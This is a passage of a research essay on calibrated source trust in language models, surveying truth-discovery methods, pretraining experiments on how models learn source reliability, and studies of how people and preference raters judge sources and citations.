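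Simulations suggest that the shortcut is harmful. In work that von Sydow and colleagues summarize, isolated reasoners who adjusted their trust in this way did about as well as reasoners who kept it fixed, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage when they started with accurate background knowledge. Von Sydow and colleagues then linked fifty simulated reasoners in a network and gave them evidence that was right 66% of the time. Those who adjusted their trust approached the truth quickly at first, but some groups split into lasting camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite view. Reasoners with fixed trust started more slowly but overtook them. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) identifies conditions in which no strategy for estimating the quality of evidence helps.

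People can also become divided without judging sources by their own opinions. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, shows that Bayesian reasoners can move further apart after seeing the same evidence when they merely start with different views of how reliable their sources are.

Plausibility is still a useful clue to whether a source is reliable. Readers have reason to doubt a source that reports snow in the Sahara every week. But a reader's sense of what is plausible is only as accurate as the beliefs it rests on, so it helps a great deal to check the source occasionally against a known outcome.

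### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Computer scientists face the same problem when websites disagree and nobody has a list of correct answers. Their methods are called *truth discovery*. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle that a source is rated highly reliable if it often makes claims that seem true, and a claim seems true if reliable sources support it. A typical program starts by assigning every source the same reliability, perhaps 0.8. It calculates how probable each claim is, resets each source's reliability to the average probability of its claims, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The program can therefore choose an answer that only a minority of sources support.

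Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example in which websites list the employers of five researchers. For one researcher, three sites give three different employers, so a vote is tied. The first site is right about all four of the other researchers, the second about three and the third about two, which breaks the tie in favour of the first. But if two more sites copy from the third, a simple vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

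Their method detects such copying from shared mistakes, because independent sites often give the same true answer but seldom the same false one. Suppose both sites are right 80% of the time, each question has a hundred possible false answers, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other site. Each true answer the sites share then multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by only 1.2, while each false answer they share multiplies them by about 400. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds that a site is probably a partial copier if the entries it shares with another site are much more or less accurate than its other entries.

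Researchers tested ways to work out who wrote 1,263 books from the listings of 877 online bookstores. On 100 books that they checked against the covers, a simple vote among the stores was right 71% of the time. Estimating each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, and detecting copying without estimating accuracy raised it to 83%. Doing both gave 87%, or 89% if the program also allowed for similar spellings. A vote among only the stores that others copied most was right 58% of the time.

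In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google applied the idea to much of the web. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts, such as a person's nationality, from web pages. Because the programs made many mistakes, the method estimated separately whether a page really stated a fact and whether the fact was true. This allowed it to score about 119 million pages for accuracy. The scores had almost no correlation with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence based on links from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also inspected 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy, though only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5.

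Twelve of the 100 sites failed that inspection because their facts were too trivial. A site about Hindi films can score well by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi, which is little evidence that it gets harder facts right. The researchers also could not yet detect copying among billions of pages, so a widely copied error could still make its publishers look accurate.

Results on smaller collections are good but uneven. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared truth-finding methods on 55 sites with stock data and 38 with flight data. The methods found the correct value for 96% of items on average, but none was consistently the best, and bad estimates of source reliability or of copying between sources could make the results worse. The answer key for stocks was a vote among five popular financial sites, so part of that success is agreement with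 well-known sources.

Truth discovery fails badly when the largest group of sources shares the same errors, because the program then rates sources higher for agreeing with that group. Looking for shared mistakes does not help, because the program has already accepted the group's answers as true. The user has the same problem with the registry on a smaller scale.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows this with 13 question-answering agents built on five language models. The largest group, six agents built on one small model, was the least accurate on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Standard methods ranked these six agents as the most reliable and did worse than a simple vote. Berti-Equille's method counts agents that share a model as roughly one vote, and it raised accuracy on 10,000 questions from 67.4% under simple voting to 70.7%.

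But the same correction does harm when the largest group is also the best, because it discards good votes. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell the two situations apart without known answers. With twenty labelled questions, picking the most accurate agent beat every method of combining the agents' votes on three of the four tests. This is strong evidence that a few known answers can be more useful than widespread agreement.

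### What calibrated source trust requires

*Calibrated source trust* is source trust whose strength matches the source's actual reliability on the matter at hand. Let $r_{s,k}$ be the share of source $s$'s claims on subject $k$ that are true. Give a model a yes-or-no claim on that subject at even prior odds, attributed to $s$ and with no other evidence, and let $q_{s,k}$ be the probability that the model assigns to it. Its trust is calibrated if

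$$q_{s,k} = r_{s,k} \quad \text{for each source and subject}$$

When the prior odds are not even, the attribution should multiply them by $r_{s,k}/(1-r_{s,k})$. No model can know $r_{s,k}$ exactly. A model that has seen only ten of an agency's past claims, nine of them right, can reasonably answer 0.83 even if the true figure is 0.90.

This definition is stricter than the usual one because it also requires the model to distinguish between sources. Forecasters call a set of probabilities calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.7 are true. Suppose half of all claims come from sources that are right 90% of the time and half from sources that are right 50% of the time. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. But when a good source contradicts a bad one, that model can only pick between them at random, while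 a model that could tell them apart would pick the good source and be right 90% of the time.

A model can also rank sources correctly and still trust all of them far too much. Berti-Equille's method, for example, recovers the order of the agents but not their actual accuracy. Better calibration can even come with worse ranking. In the tests of Knowledge-Based Trust that started without known answers, Dong and colleagues found that their main method gave better-calibrated probabilities than an older one but was slightly worse at ranking true facts above false ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures *source discernment*, the correlation between how far a model changes its answer and how reliable the source is. This correlation would be the same if the model moved twice as far every time, so a model can score high and still trust sources far too much. The paper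 separates two reasons for a low score: the model may misjudge how reliable sources are, or it may judge them well and not use the judgment.

How strongly a source should be believed also depends on the subject. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one source's reliability can vary a lot between domains. If the registry is right about 98% of birth dates but only 60% of occupations, a model that trusts it at the average of 79% on both will trust its birth dates too little and its occupations too much. However, narrower subjects leave fewer past claims to learn from. Knowledge-Based Trust deals with a similar shortage by grouping pages that have too few facts with other pages on the same website and making one estimate for the group.

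Finally, a model can trust each source the right amount and still combine them wrongly. Suppose only the two dates are possible, and the model correctly trusts the registry at 0.98 and each of the forty posts about the councillor at 0.6. If it treats the posts as independent, it will favour their date by more than 200,000 to 1. If it accounts for the fact that they all copy one post, it will give the registry's date a probability of 0.97.

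## What does a model learn about sources before preference training?

Pretraining rewards a base model for matching its training text. If most documents give the wrong birthday for a town councillor, the model scores better by predicting that date. But documents also contain clues about their source, and a model that picks up these clues can predict the rest of the text better. What a base model knows about sources depends on how far these clues counteract the effect of how often a claim appears.

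### Why text prediction favours frequency

Suppose 100 documents answer the same question in the same format, 60 of them with a falsehood and 40 with the truth. If a model gives the falsehood probability $q$ and the truth $1-q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.42, so further training would push it back toward the falsehood. If the developer has the model always give its most probable answer, it will give the falsehood every time, not 60% of the time.

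In the councillor's case, forty posts give the wrong date and one registry entry gives the right one, so the best-fitting probability of the wrong date would be 40/41, or about 98%. Developers usually remove near-duplicate pages before training, as *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes. This lowers the count, but reworded copies can survive.

The words "in the same format" matter in this calculation. If the text shows what kind of document it is, the model can learn a different answer for each kind. Its answer $a$ to a question $x$ is then a mixture over kinds of document $k$:

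$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, k)$$

Suppose official records answer a question with 21 March 98% of the time, and social media posts do so 2% of the time. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 that the question begins a post and 0.1 that it begins an official record, it gives 21 March a probability of about 0.12. Swapping those two probabilities raises this to about 0.88, though the model has learned the same things about the sources in both cases. Text prediction rewards the model for learning what each kind of source says, but not for answering like the better source when the question names no source.

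Experiments with controlled data show the effect of frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on worked mathematics problems, some solved correctly and others by a consistently applied false rule. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of the pairs tested. When 80% used it, they did so in 90% of pairs.

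The frequency of names in training data also affects which true statements a model recognizes. OLMo2-13B, an open model with published training data, accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often names appear in that data, about 11 terabytes of text. The models they tested recognized facts about siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring places better when the statement began with the common name and ended with the rare one. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. These models had already been through instruction tuning, so post-training had evidently not removed the imbalance.

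### When errors vary, the truth has an advantage

Krestnikov's main question was whether a model would prefer correct solutions if they were no more frequent than wrong ones. Data compression gives one reason to expect that it would. A model's loss measures how many bits it would take to store the text with the model's help, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. One set of arithmetic rules generates all the correct solutions, but if the errors follow no pattern, the model has to memorize each one separately. On this account, a model comes to favour truth because truth is easier to compress, and it should show no preference for truth over a false system that is equally simple.

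The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov objects that this test favours the truth whenever errors vary. If half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split equally among ten different errors, a model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer wins every comparison by ten to one, although the model has no preference for truth. With $N$ equally common errors, each has a probability of $0.5/N$, so adding more kinds of error improves the score without changing the model's preference.

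The corrected measure counts every error that the generator could have produced. If the model gives the correct answer probability $c$ and the possible errors probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the correct answer's share is

$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_N}$$

A model that only matches frequencies now scores exactly 50% for any $N$. The main experiment used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

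| Model size (parameters) | Correct answer beats one varied error | Correct share against all varied errors | Correct share against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The pairwise test suggests a strong preference for truth at every size, but the corrected measure shows a much smaller preference, and only in the largest of these models. The low shares for the smaller models do not mean that they preferred falsehoods, because small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training. In a related test with no false solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a share of only 64%. On a second set of problems, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference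 appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters. Shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities, so the last column of the table uses only solutions of equal length. On these solutions, the models showed no preference for the truth.

The same pattern holds in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was about 55 to 57% against unpredictable errors and about 50% against one consistent false rule. In a third version, the errors varied but were predictable, because the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add to a product. The correct answer's share fell to about 43 to 45%. Even so, at 474 million parameters the correct answer still beat the specific wrong answer given by the rule, by 65% to 35%. The share fell below half because the model also gave probability to other possible errors, which may only mean that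 it was less certain about the arithmetic.

The compression account also predicts that a false rule should compete less well with the truth as it becomes more complicated. Krestnikov tested rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so they did not rise with complexity as predicted. Krestnikov claimed evidence for compression as the mechanism in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that claim in the revised version. The 55.6% for the simplest rule is also an unexplained exception to the finding that consistent false rules do about as well as the truth. The experiments do support the conclusion that it matters whether a model can predict the errors.

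Unrelated mistakes, like those from independent sources, rarely coincide. When Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on four varied errors for every correct solution, the models gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, although only 20% of the training solutions were correct. The errors got more in total, but it was split among different wrong answers, so a model that gives its most probable answer could still often be right. The forty posts about the councillor all give 12 March, so their probability is not split. A base model therefore has some protection against scattered mistakes but very little against a widely copied one.

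### Can a model learn that one source is more reliable?

The problems in those experiments had no sources attached. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could teach a model to internalize more of what a reliable source says. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, and facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions per person about things like occupation and nationality. In most of the data, they replaced each name with a random string, or alias. A "definition" linked the alias to the person. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" states that *xyz* is Cleopatra, and the tag *qwerty* plays the role of a source. The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

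In the first stage of training, the experimenters trained the model on definitions that each matched an alias to a person and carried one of two tags. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag were reliable, so if *xyz* was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described *xyz* as a queen. Definitions with the other tag were unreliable, so if *abc* was defined as Socrates, the answers described someone else, such as a person who had lived in the United Kingdom. About 1,000 people were introduced with each tag. In the second stage, the experimenters trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, about 320 for each tag. They then asked it questions about these new aliases without showing the definitions or the tags.

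The model answered more questions correctly about the aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. It had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition about equally well, since the training loss was nearly the same for both, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

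They then varied how reliable the tags were. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between the tags. When it was right for 95% of people, the model internalized its few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones, even though the questions and answers in training contradicted the false definitions. This is a *source shortcut*, in which the model relies on the source's name instead of assessing the content. The shortcut is desirable for claims that nobody can check, but here the name outweighed evidence the model had against the claim.

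The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other language models, including Llama 2 7B, and in an image classifier. But it depended on word order. On direct questions about who an alias referred to, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, after the alias. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that "B is A", and ordinary prose does not keep names and facts in one order.

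One result does not fit the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, the experimenters also used a third tag, which the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases defined with this new tag than on those defined with the reliable tag, even though a source with a perfect record should do better than one with no record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this. When they ran both stages together, the reliable tag did better, as expected. The two-stage result is therefore better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to favour the reliable one.

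### How past reliability could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two possible mechanisms, the first of which involves *gradients*. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example changes the model's parameters. If the gradient for a definition points in a similar direction to the gradient for questions about the same alias, learning the definition also improves the model's answers to those questions. After the first stage, these gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag, even for definitions the model had not yet seen.

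Training on small random batches of examples is thought to favour parameters at which different examples would change the model in similar ways, and this tendency weakens as batches get larger. Consistent with this, the difference between the tags shrank with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each batch contained almost all the data. But the model's accuracy also fell overall, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

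The other possibility is *selective retrieval*, in which the model stores the two tags' definitions in different places and learns to look up only the reliable ones. If it did this by checking which tag had defined an alias, its activations should contain that information while it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the tag from the activations, but it failed for definitions in their standard word order. This suggests that a fact's source affects how training stores the fact in the model's parameters, and that the model does not retrieve the source later to determine whether to use the fact. If so, asking the model about the source afterwards may reveal little.

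These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models internalized false claims from documents explicitly labeled as false. One difference is that the model had seen the unreliable tag contradicted in about a thousand cases before the test, whereas the false documents only carried notices that their contents were untrue. Changing how a model learns from a source may take many failed predictions, not just a warning. No experiment has compared the two directly on the same model.

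### TechNews and BusinessNews

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used sources with more natural names and varied their reliability. They trained the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For example, only one might report that a chatbot answers in German. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which matched one outlet's version or the other's. TechNews's reliability was the proportion of these that matched its version, and BusinessNews's was the remainder. The researchers then tested which outlet's description the model would give for the other 20 chatbots.

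When TechNews was 100% reliable, the model gave that outlet's description 98% of the time. It did so 100% of the time when TechNews was 90% reliable, and 92% of the time when TechNews was 75% reliable. When both outlets were 50% reliable, it chose TechNews 60% of the time, perhaps because the name suits a story about chatbots. Each outlet gave one version for the test chatbots, so the frequency of the claims cannot explain the choice. The model must have used what it had learned about the outlets from the other 40 chatbots.

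This is the cleanest evidence that a model can learn a source's reliability from a mixed record. It doesn't show that the model's trust was calibrated. If TechNews is right three times in four, a model gets the most answers right by always repeating its version, but a calibrated model would give that version a probability of 75%. Berglund and colleagues report only which description the model gave, so the model could have assigned it a probability of 75% or 99%. The result also covers only recall of descriptions. When they tried to get models to behave as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

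*Abduction* is inference to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this experiment and that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as abduction, in which the models infer a hypothesis about how reliable a source is. This interpretation describes what the models achieved but does not distinguish between the mechanisms.

### Reliability or agreement with the majority?

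In all these experiments, the only sign of a source's reliability was whether other training text agreed with it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each biography began with a phrase such as "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, additional biographies with no source agreed with one group's version or the other's. For the rest, each group's version appeared once.

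When the additional biographies supported the two groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between them on the remaining people. When the biographies supported one group nine times out of ten, the model clearly favoured that group's version. It could even learn such a preference from issue numbers, when volumes of an invented "Global News" numbered below 1,000 agreed with the majority and those above 1,000 did not. No particular word marked the better source, so the model had to compare numbers.

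All the facts were invented, so neither group of newspapers was more truthful. The model learned which newspapers agreed with most of its training text. A newspaper that specialized in correcting popular myths would get a poor rating, as it would in truth discovery without an answer key.

Li and colleagues also looked for preferences that models already had from pretraining. They wrote conflicting biographies in different styles, trained the model on both, and checked which version it then assigned a higher probability. It favoured newspaper style over the style of a novel in 64% of cases and over social media style in 61%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. The preference for newspaper style held when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, and in Pythia models it grew with size. At 6.9 billion parameters, Pythia favoured newspaper style over social media style in 77%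 of cases.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches models something about the credibility of different kinds of text. However, formal text may simply be easier to learn from, since the model also learned facts from newspaper and scientific text faster when nothing contradicted them. Li and colleagues favor agreement between sources as the explanation, because they could remove the preference for newspapers over novels by supporting both equally, or reverse it by supporting the novels nine times out of ten. This shows that agreement can change the preference in later training, but testing whether it produced the preference in pretraining would take a pretraining experiment that they could not afford.

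Formal style is at best a rough guide to reliability. A model that relies on it will underrate a careful amateur who spells badly and overrate a fabricated press release.

### Adding web addresses to the training text

In most pretraining, the model doesn't see a document's address. Developers could add it, and several groups have tested whether this helps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) began with artificial data in *Physics of Language Models*. One-eighth of the training text was useful biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that the model saw each person less than once on average. The junk reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored per parameter by a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two. With the token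 and 300 repetitions of each useful biography, the model stored as much as one trained for 100 repetitions without junk.

Nobody told the model what the token meant, so Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models could also learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge if developers put domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of documents. But the useful biographies were no more accurate than the junk. They were useful because they were repeated, so the token marked text that was worth memorizing. A site full of commonly repeated errors could be worth memorizing in the same sense.

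In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real web pages. They put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. The model was trained to predict only the text that followed the domain name. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without domain names averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

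In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the average score was again 56.7%. The model therefore did not need to recognize good sites by their names. Short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, worked about as well, so grouping similar documents seems to be enough. The model may learn to give more weight to the useful groups, as in the experiments with tags, or it may just organize its knowledge better without learning which groups are good. Gao and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

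*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) later found that full web addresses sped up training but quality scores and broad topic labels did not. Fan and colleagues then showed that the quality scores had been too coarse. A score with only three levels made no difference, but with a finer version of the same score, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, as it did with the web address. Using both gave no lasting benefit over using neither. The quality score came from a program that imitated another model's ratings of how educational a page was, so it measured something closer to credibility than to reliability.

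Training with labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on text generated by artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a short unlabelled prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Most questions to an assistant are short and name no source, so a model that had relied on labels might be worse at judging what kind of document would answer them well.

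Labels can even teach a model to report where its answers come from. *DebugLM* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to tag each answer with the dataset behind it, and the model named the right dataset 96% of the time on average over five datasets. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier reached 98% using untagged answers, so the datasets were easy to tell apart. Telling registry entries from posts that mention the same date would be much harder. A model that can name its source may also still trust it too much or too little.

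### What remains for later training

A base model can know more about sources than its default answers suggest. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before questions to their model, without changing its parameters. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% after the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. In terms of the mixture formula, the address changed the probability that the model was continuing a trivia page, which changed its answers.

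An ordinary base model of the same size, trained without web addresses, hardly responded to such prompts. Addresses invented to suit each benchmark changed its average score by 0.1 points. It did produce less toxic text after Wikipedia's address, so it had learned something about the site. Gao and colleagues also cite Weller and colleagues, who found that adding "according to Wikipedia" to a prompt improved models' answers. Models with well over a billion parameters may respond differently to addresses, since both implicit meta-learning and the preference for newspaper style increased with size.

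Post-training could therefore improve an assistant's answers without teaching it anything new about sources, just by making it answer every question as a good reference work would. In the example with the mixture formula, this raises the probability of the councillor's correct birthday from 0.12 to 0.88. The assistant would have a fixed preference for one kind of text, though this would look like better judgment of sources. Such a preference fails on subjects where the usual reference works are wrong or out of date.

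A base model also has little practice in comparing sources side by side. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, notes that models often do not see several documents together in training, let alone several on the same subject. It adds that the models trained with source labels so far are small demonstrations without modern post-training. A model must therefore rely mostly on later training to learn how to weigh a registry entry against forty posts in a single prompt and notice that the posts are copies.

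Later training would also have to supply evidence about truth other than agreement among documents. The councillor's case may not need such evidence. If the registry agrees with most other text about most people, a model can learn to trust it from those cases and still follow it in the one case where forty posts contradict it, just as GPT-3 followed TechNews on chatbots it had no other evidence about. But a model cannot learn in this way to trust a source that is usually right when the majority is wrong, however much text it reads.

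## What do people reward when they judge sources and answers?

A preference label can teach a model about sources only if the sources affected the labeller's choice. The model can learn which sources tend to be right from labellers who know this and notice who made each claim. If labellers mostly notice how many references an answer has, the model learns to go by that number instead.

### How people judge sources

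In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four questions, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students read a submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Students learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones. But their opinions shifted toward the article's conclusion in a net of about 23% of cases with trusted sources, compared with about 7% with distrusted ones.

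Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, which psychologists call the *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember the content but stop connecting it with its source. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the speaker restored the difference.

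Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated each time, whether they were true or false. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed that repetition raised ratings even for falsehoods that contradicted facts the participants already knew, such as the name of the skirt that Scotsmen wear.

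Knowing that a source is unreliable only partly protects people from believing it. In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992), Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci told participants which speakers were truthful. Participants rated a statement as less true if they remembered that an untruthful speaker had made it. Familiarity separately raised the ratings, so a repeated statement from an untruthful speaker could still seem truer than a new one. Begg and colleagues concluded that people recall a source deliberately, whereas familiarity influences them without their intending it. A labeller who has seen 12 March on social media all week may therefore find that date more believable without remembering where it came from.

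Young children can keep track of who has been right. Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris (2004) had three- and four-year-olds watch two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one wrongly. Children who noticed which person was wrong tended to believe the other one about the name of an unfamiliar object. In a 2007 study by Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues, four-year-olds preferred an informant who was right 75% of the time to one who was right 25% of the time. Three-year-olds distinguished between informants only when one had made no mistakes. But Kathleen Corriveau, Maria Fusaro and Harris found in 2009 that preschoolers also sided with a majority of informants against a lone dissenter, and afterwards continued to trust a member of the majority more than the dissenter.

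Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. Their reasoning is evolutionary. If listening usually harmed listeners, they would stop listening, and speakers would then gain nothing by speaking. People use some of these mechanisms to judge the source's competence and goodwill, which are similar to Fricker's competence and sincerity. They use others to compare the content with what they already believe. This takes effort, so it makes sense for people to check more carefully when a mistake would harm them. A paid labeller has little at stake in a stranger's question and may rely on cues that take little effort to assess.

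Some of those cues have little to do with accuracy. Schuster and colleagues review studies which found that people consider men and people with academic titles more credible, and that Americans trust local news more than national news.

### What pooled ratings can capture

Human ratings can still contain good information about the quality of sources. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news websites, which were a mix of mainstream outlets, strongly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated news. Democrats and Republicans disagreed considerably, but both groups trusted the mainstream outlets more than the others. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional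 fact-checkers.

Averaging raters' judgments partly cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. The average of a thousand raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent raters, by the formula for correlated measurements given earlier. A reward model pools judgments in a similar way, even if only one person labels each pair of answers, because it fits a single scoring rule to all the labels. It can therefore learn something that most labellers know only vaguely, but it also learns their shared prejudices.

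Pennycook and Rand also found that the crowd did much worse when ratings from people who had never heard of an outlet were excluded. Much of the crowd's skill evidently came from distrusting unfamiliar names. This distrust works well when the unfamiliar sites mostly publish fabrications, but it would penalize a small town's civil registry. The participants were also asked directly about outlets, while someone comparing two long answers may never think about them.

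### What users of Search Arena voted for

Search Arena was a public website where users could compare AI answers that included web references. A user asked a question, received answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and could then vote for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, collected over seven weeks from March to May 2025 from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the questions were simple factual lookups. The rest included requests for analysis, recommendations and practical guidance.

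The votes are noisy but not random. Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons. When neither the expert nor the user called a tie, they agreed 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting.

To find out what users rewarded, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_j \gamma_j d_j\Big)$$

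Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, and $d_j$ is the difference between the answers on feature $j$, such as the number of citations, converted to a common scale. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ shows how strongly that feature goes with winning. If the two models are equally strong and the answers differ by one unit on one feature, the coefficients translate into these chances:

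| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |
| Technology sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 52% |
| Community sites and blogs, such as Substack | 0.061 | 52% |
| Social media, such as TikTok | 0.057 | 51% |
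| Wikipedia and similar sites | −0.071 | 48% |

The most worrying result is that users favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. These three results come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations. A program built on language models split each answer into claims and checked each against the page it cited. Any mistakes it made would blur the difference between supporting and irrelevant citations, so users may be somewhat more discerning than the coefficients suggest. Some of the irrelevant pages were also close to the topic, so users would have had to read them carefully to see that they didn't support the claim.

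The negative coefficient for Wikipedia may reflect how well its articles fit the questions rather than how people judge reliability. After reading rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its articles are often long and broad, so they may not address the user's question directly, and that they are a poor choice for questions that need current information. In one example, a user asked about sports news and preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's more up-to-date sports pages. Relevance could also help explain the preference for technology sites, because comparisons of technology products were the largest topic among the English questions.

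The researchers stress that their analysis is correlational. For example, a model that searches more thoroughly may both give better answers and cite more pages, so users could be rewarding the better answers rather than the citations. Testing the effect of citations alone would require an experiment that adds or removes them while leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. The votes also don't show which answer was true, and a user who asks a factual question often cannot tell.

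### Researchers who could open the sources

Experts seem to reward different things. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. Both answers drew on the same retrieved papers, and the researchers could look at the cited sources. A second dataset contained 169 comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level training.

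Both groups preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. In the large dataset, an answer that was one standard deviation ahead in citation diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one that was equally far ahead in citation count was 3.5 points less likely. In the small dataset, the effects were +11.7 and −6.5 points. The annotators in the small dataset also penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, by 10.1 points per standard deviation, which is sensible because a mismatch can be a sign that references may be invented.

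These results conflict with Search Arena's less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of the number of citations with diversity held constant, so a higher number largely means citing the same sources again. An expert could dislike that repetition and still welcome a new source.

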